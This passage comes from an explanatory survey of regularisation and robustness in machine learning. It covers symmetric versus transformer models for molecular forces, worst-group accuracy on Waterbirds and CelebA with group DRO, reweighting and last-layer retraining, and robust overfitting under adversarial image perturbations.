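The results leave some doubt about whether symmetry itself produces the steeper curves. EGNN has the symmetry built in, yet its exponent is close to the basic network's. The simpler version of eSEN was already symmetric, but eSEN improved when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave it more detailed geometric features. Much of the difference may come from the level of geometric detail a network represents. The models were also small enough to train on a single graphics processor.

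In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) reached a different result. They trained an ordinary transformer with a billion parameters on the same data as eSEN, first to predict rounded values of the energies and forces and then the exact ones. With a similar number of operations, its accuracy was competitive with eSEN's on some measures, including for molecules with unfamiliar compositions.

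The transformer also learned some of the physics that designers usually build in. The influence of one atom on another dropped off at about 6 to 12 ångströms, the range at which designers of symmetric networks usually cut it off by hand. On artificial data with a known law of attraction, the learned influence resembled the true law even in small models and came closer with more data and parameters.

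These two studies are hard to reconcile, but they used very different unconstrained networks. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found ordinary transformers unstable on this task and instead used a basic message-passing network, which got worse as they made it deeper. The exponent of 0.142 may therefore describe that network more than unconstrained networks in general. Similarly, ResNets seemed to have reached a limit on photographs until researchers trained better convolutional networks. A fair test would train a strong transformer and a strong symmetric network with equal care at several training budgets and compare them by running time.

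Some symmetries are so easy to build in that this test hardly matters. Reordering the atoms in a molecule's file changes nothing physical, and a transformer respects this symmetry automatically if it receives no information about the order. Kreiman and colleagues found that their model could also learn the symmetry from data, but they don't recommend leaving it out of the architecture.

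## Accuracy on the worst-served group and under deliberate perturbation

Most of the comparisons so far scored a model by its average error on new data. A model can have a low average error and still fail on a small group of inputs, or on pictures altered in ways a person would hardly notice. Weight decay added at most 1.6 percentage points to average accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests. A constraint can add tens of points to accuracy on the worst-served group or on altered pictures.

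### Birds on the wrong background

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a data set called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95 per cent of training images.

| Group | Training images | Share |
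|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95 per cent of such images and wrong on every image in the two small groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. The test set has equal numbers of each kind of bird on both backgrounds, so that accuracy on the small groups can be measured. The average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set.

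They fine-tuned a ResNet50, pretrained on ImageNet, in two ways. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. At each step, group DRO picks a group at random and draws an example from it. It then raises that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to 1, and multiplies the gradient step by the group's weight. This requires a group label for every training image, but not for new ones.

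The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The strong penalty on the squared weights is 10,000 times the usual one.

| Constraint | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, 300 epochs | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Stopping after one epoch | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

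Both constraints slightly lower average accuracy. They raise accuracy on the worst group under group DRO but sharply lower it under ordinary training. With the usual penalty, the network fits every training image. A stronger constraint forces it to get some wrong, and under ordinary training these are the images that matter least to the average. After one epoch of ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group was only 7.1 per cent even on the training images, compared with 74.2 per cent under group DRO. The constraint brings training and test accuracy closer together, but the training objective determines which group loses accuracy as a result.

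Results were similar on CelebA, a set of 162,770 celebrity faces classified by hair colour, in which the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. With group DRO, the strong penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1 to 86.7 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 94.7 to 93.5 per cent. For a language model used to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, early stopping with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4 to 77.7 per cent, but a stronger penalty did not help.

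Small groups also overfit more. In the strongly penalised group DRO network, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant, so the correction for the smallest group (56 images) is about eight times that for the largest (3,498). The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

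These gains depend on good tuning data. The validation set had the same balanced backgrounds as the test set. A validation set drawn at random from the training data would contain only a handful of waterbirds on land, and Sagawa and colleagues expect choosing settings with so few examples to be harder and noisier.

### Why extra weight on rare groups fades

A simpler method than group DRO is to multiply each example's loss by a fixed weight, such as the inverse of its group's share of the data. A waterbird on land then gets about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. This weighting stops working once a model fits all the training data.

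In linear regression, when every training error is zero, the weighted loss is also zero for any example weights. Gradient descent starting from zero only adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients, so it reaches the same minimum-norm solution with or without weights.

A classifier's loss never quite reaches zero, so the argument takes another step. Let s be the length of a linear classifier's coefficient vector, and let m be an example's margin, its distance from the boundary on the correct side. The usual loss on a well-classified example is about e^(−sm). With a weight w it becomes

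w e^(−sm) = e^(−s(m − (log w)/s))

The weight therefore acts like moving the example closer to the boundary by (log w)/s. Once the classifier separates the training data, a longer coefficient vector always lowers the loss, so s keeps growing. With w = 62, the shift is 0.41 at s = 10 and 0.004 at s = 1,000. In the limit, weighted and unweighted training give the same max-margin classifier, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. A penalty or early stopping limits the growth of s, so the weights still have an effect.

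In practice, the max-margin solution is a long way off. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, trained linear classifiers on the internal features of image and language networks, and the classifiers had still not reached it after ten times the usual number of steps. This may be part of the reason group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds under the usual penalty, although it gained nothing on CelebA. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, showing that when the classes are separable, importance weights change how fast a linear model converges.

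The argument also depends on the form of the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier demonstrations of the failure all used losses that fall exponentially. If the loss fell like 1/(sm)^k, a weight w would have the same effect as dividing the margin by w^(1/k) for any value of s, so its effect would not fade as s grows.

With the penalty and the stopping time tuned, fixed weights reached 88.0 per cent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7 for ordinary training and 91.4 for group DRO. On the sentence task, fixed weights did slightly worse than ordinary training.

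### Larger models and the cost of memorising exceptions

If constraints make reweighting work, enlarging the model to remove them should make it fail. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, using group weights and no added penalty. On CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet10 from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6 per cent. The widest networks fitted all the training data and had lower average error, but their worst-group errors were above 60 per cent. On Waterbirds, they trained a classifier on random combinations of a fixed network's features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6 per cent, with 90 random features. Models that fitted all the training images had worst-group errors of at least 42.4 per cent.

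They attribute this to the number of examples a model has to memorise. Their simulation has 3,000 examples, each with 100 core features and 100 spurious ones. A core feature is the label, +1 or −1, plus noise of variance 100. A spurious feature is the background, also +1 or −1, plus noise of variance 1. The background matches the label in 90 per cent of examples.

Averaging the core features leaves noise with a standard deviation of 1, which gives the wrong sign for about 16 per cent of examples. Averaging the spurious features identifies the background almost perfectly. To fit all the training data, a model that relies on the core features must memorise about 480 examples, while one that relies on the background must memorise only the 300 where the background is misleading.

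As with the weak features in the gene data, each memorised exception adds about the same amount to the sum of squared coefficients. Minimising the norm therefore favours the model with fewer exceptions, which here is the one that uses the background. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, and relying on the background would give it a high loss on the heavily weighted minority, so it learns the core features.

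By this rough count, the crossover comes when the minority makes up about 16 per cent of the data. In the simulation, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 per cent, and very large ones levelled off at about 55 per cent. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better on the worst group too.

The account suggests discarding data until every group is as small as the smallest. On CelebA this keeps only 3.4 per cent of the images. A large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent and an average error of 11.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 and 11.3 for the best small network trained on all the data with weighting. Removing common examples reduces the number of exceptions that a model relying on the core features would have to memorise, whereas weighting leaves that number unchanged.

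Larger models do not, in general, do worse on rare groups. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained networks of many widths and depths without group weights and found that larger networks were never clearly worse on the worst group. Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and the sentence task, and a 152-layer ResNet had about 18 per cent less worst-group error on Waterbirds than an 18-layer one. Size made no clear difference to networks trained from scratch. These results are compatible with the CelebA and Waterbirds experiments, where unweighted models of every size did badly on the worst group and size did harm by undoing the benefit of the weights. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) finds that larger models can lower worst-group accuracy but generally raise it when combined with suitable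 pretraining and balanced classes.

### Whether retraining the last layer is enough

A network trained on Waterbirds may use the background to classify birds and still have learned what the birds look like. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network normally on Waterbirds and tested it on birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent on the normal test images. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5 per cent. The first network's earlier layers had learned the birds almost as well as they could, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

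Kirichenko and colleagues' remedy is to keep the earlier layers and fit a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly above the 91.4 of group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. The new layer needs regularisation because the held-out set is small relative to the number of features. They penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero, and average ten fits on different balanced subsets.

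Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced the gain on Waterbirds and then tried last-layer retraining on skin photographs. Nearly half of the benign cases have a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant cases without a patch from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, but accuracy on benign cases without a patch fell from 94.3 to 77.7 per cent, and average accuracy fell from 90.1 to 87.4 per cent.

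Le and colleagues traced part of the problem to units that respond to both the lesion and the patch. A new last layer can switch off a unit that detects only patches, but it can't separate two signals that one unit has mixed. Maps of the image regions that influenced each decision showed that patches still had some influence on the retrained network, though such maps are not always reliable. Kirichenko and colleagues had found a related limit in an artificial task. When a simple cue matched the label in every training example and the real cue was much harder to learn, the network's features did not preserve enough information about the real cue.

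Hill and colleagues then investigated the source of the gain, because earlier work had reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training set. They varied the balance of the two sets independently. Retraining improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and its results were close to those of a whole network trained on data with the same balance. The gain therefore comes mostly from the balanced data. Retraining the last layer takes little computation and needs only a small amount of such data, and it is enough if the earlier layers represent the real and misleading cues separately.

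### Small changes chosen to cause errors

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing every pixel very slightly. The change is commonly limited to 8 levels per pixel on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The standard attack starts from a random change within the limit, then takes ten steps. Each step moves every pixel by 2 levels in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, and any change beyond the limit is cut back to it. Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains the network on attacked versions of its training images. Robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong after an attack, so a stronger attack could raise it.

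Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked test error throughout adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, robust test error was lowest shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 of 200, and then rose while the error on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. The table gives the percentage errors of the network at its most robust point and at the end of training. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and the perturbation limit for ImageNet was 4 levels.

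| Data set | Robust error, best point | Robust error, end | Ordinary error, best point | Ordinary error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

On the three smaller data sets, ordinary error fell slightly over the same period, so a developer who watched only ordinary accuracy would keep training. On ImageNet both errors rose, though they also fluctuated a lot from epoch to epoch.

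Stopping training when robust error was lowest on 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images recovered nearly all of the lost robustness. With a smaller network, this gave a robust error of 46.9 per cent, compared with 46.7 at the best possible stopping point. Other forms of regularisation helped less when training ran to the end, even with their strengths tuned. Final robust error was 48.8 and 49.1 per cent with two kinds of data augmentation, and 55.2 with a penalty on the squared weights. Rice and colleagues also found that, with early stopping, the original form of adversarial training matched nearly all the improvements claimed for newer methods.

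Wider networks were more robust, both at their best point in training and at the end, and their robust error followed a double-descent curve as width grew. Training longer made networks of every width less robust. Width and training time both raise a network's effective complexity by Nakkiran and colleagues' definition, but here they had opposite effects on robustness. Most of these runs lasted 200 epochs, compared with 4,000 in the best-known double descent experiment, so robustness could still recover with longer training.

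Rice and colleagues reduced the robust error at the best point in training to 40.2 per cent by adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier. This was the only method that clearly improved on early stopping alone, and it still needed early stopping because the robust error fluctuated widely late in training. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models. A sample that is large enough for ordinary accuracy can therefore be too small for robust accuracy, and regularisation keeps helping for longer. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is severe for large perturbations and mild when the limit is 2 levels.

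### Robust overfitting without noise

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) proved in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that noise is not necessary for this harm, although it seems a likely cause because an attack magnifies whatever a network has wrongly memorised. They study linear regression with independent, equal-variance features and outputs that follow the true coefficients β exactly, where β has length 1. Without noise, the best ridge penalty for ordinary error is zero.

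The attacker may move an input by a distance of up to ε, but only at right angles to β, so that the correct output does not change. Split the estimated coefficients into a part along β, which falls short of the true value by p, and a part at right angles to β, with length q. Before the attack, the prediction error is a normal variable with variance R = p² + q². The worst attack moves the prediction by a further εq, in whichever direction makes the error larger. The average size of a normal variable with variance R is √(2R/π), so the expected squared error is

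robust risk = R + ε²q² + 2εq√(2R/π)

Ordinary error weights p² and q² equally, but the attack increases only the error from q. A small ridge penalty λ raises R by an amount proportional to λ² and lowers q by an amount proportional to λ. The second effect is larger when λ is small enough, so some positive penalty must reduce the robust risk. The table shows this for the 500-feature regression with 250 examples, no noise and ε = 0.4, using the paper's large-dimension formulas.

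| Penalty λ | p² | q² | Ordinary risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.766 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.746 |
| 250 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.780 |

The gain is small here but grows with the number of features per example. With 50 examples, the exact fit has a robust risk of 1.10, which is worse than always predicting zero.

The sign of the best penalty depends on the direction of the disturbance. Patil and colleagues found that, without noise, a negative penalty can be best when the test inputs vary more along the true signal. In Donhauser and colleagues' problem, the extra variation is at right angles to the signal and favours a positive penalty. Ranade and Sahai's overshooting predictors are sensitive to perturbation for a similar reason.

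For classification, Donhauser and colleagues studied adversarially trained linear models in which the true label depends on a single feature and the attacker can change every feature by a small amount. With eight times as many features as training examples and no wrong labels, weakening the penalty beyond the point where the model fitted every attacked training example raised both the robust and the ordinary error. They attribute this to how the weights are spread, an explanation they support with simulations but have not proved. The harm from such an attack is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, so it is greatest when a model puts a little weight on each of many features. To keep even its hardest training example far from the boundary, a model must use that example's own pattern, which involves all the features. With a penalty, the model can instead have a good margin on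 average, which requires fewer features.

In one of their simulations, deliberately flipping some of the training labels made the unpenalised classifier more robust, because it could no longer fit every example. A tuned penalty still did better, so this is no reason to add wrong labels.

Donhauser and colleagues also trained small networks to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, after removing doubtful examples, and the networks were more robust when training stopped early. But their proofs cover only linear models and the exact fits that gradient descent finds. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) points out that other methods might fit the training data exactly and still be robust.
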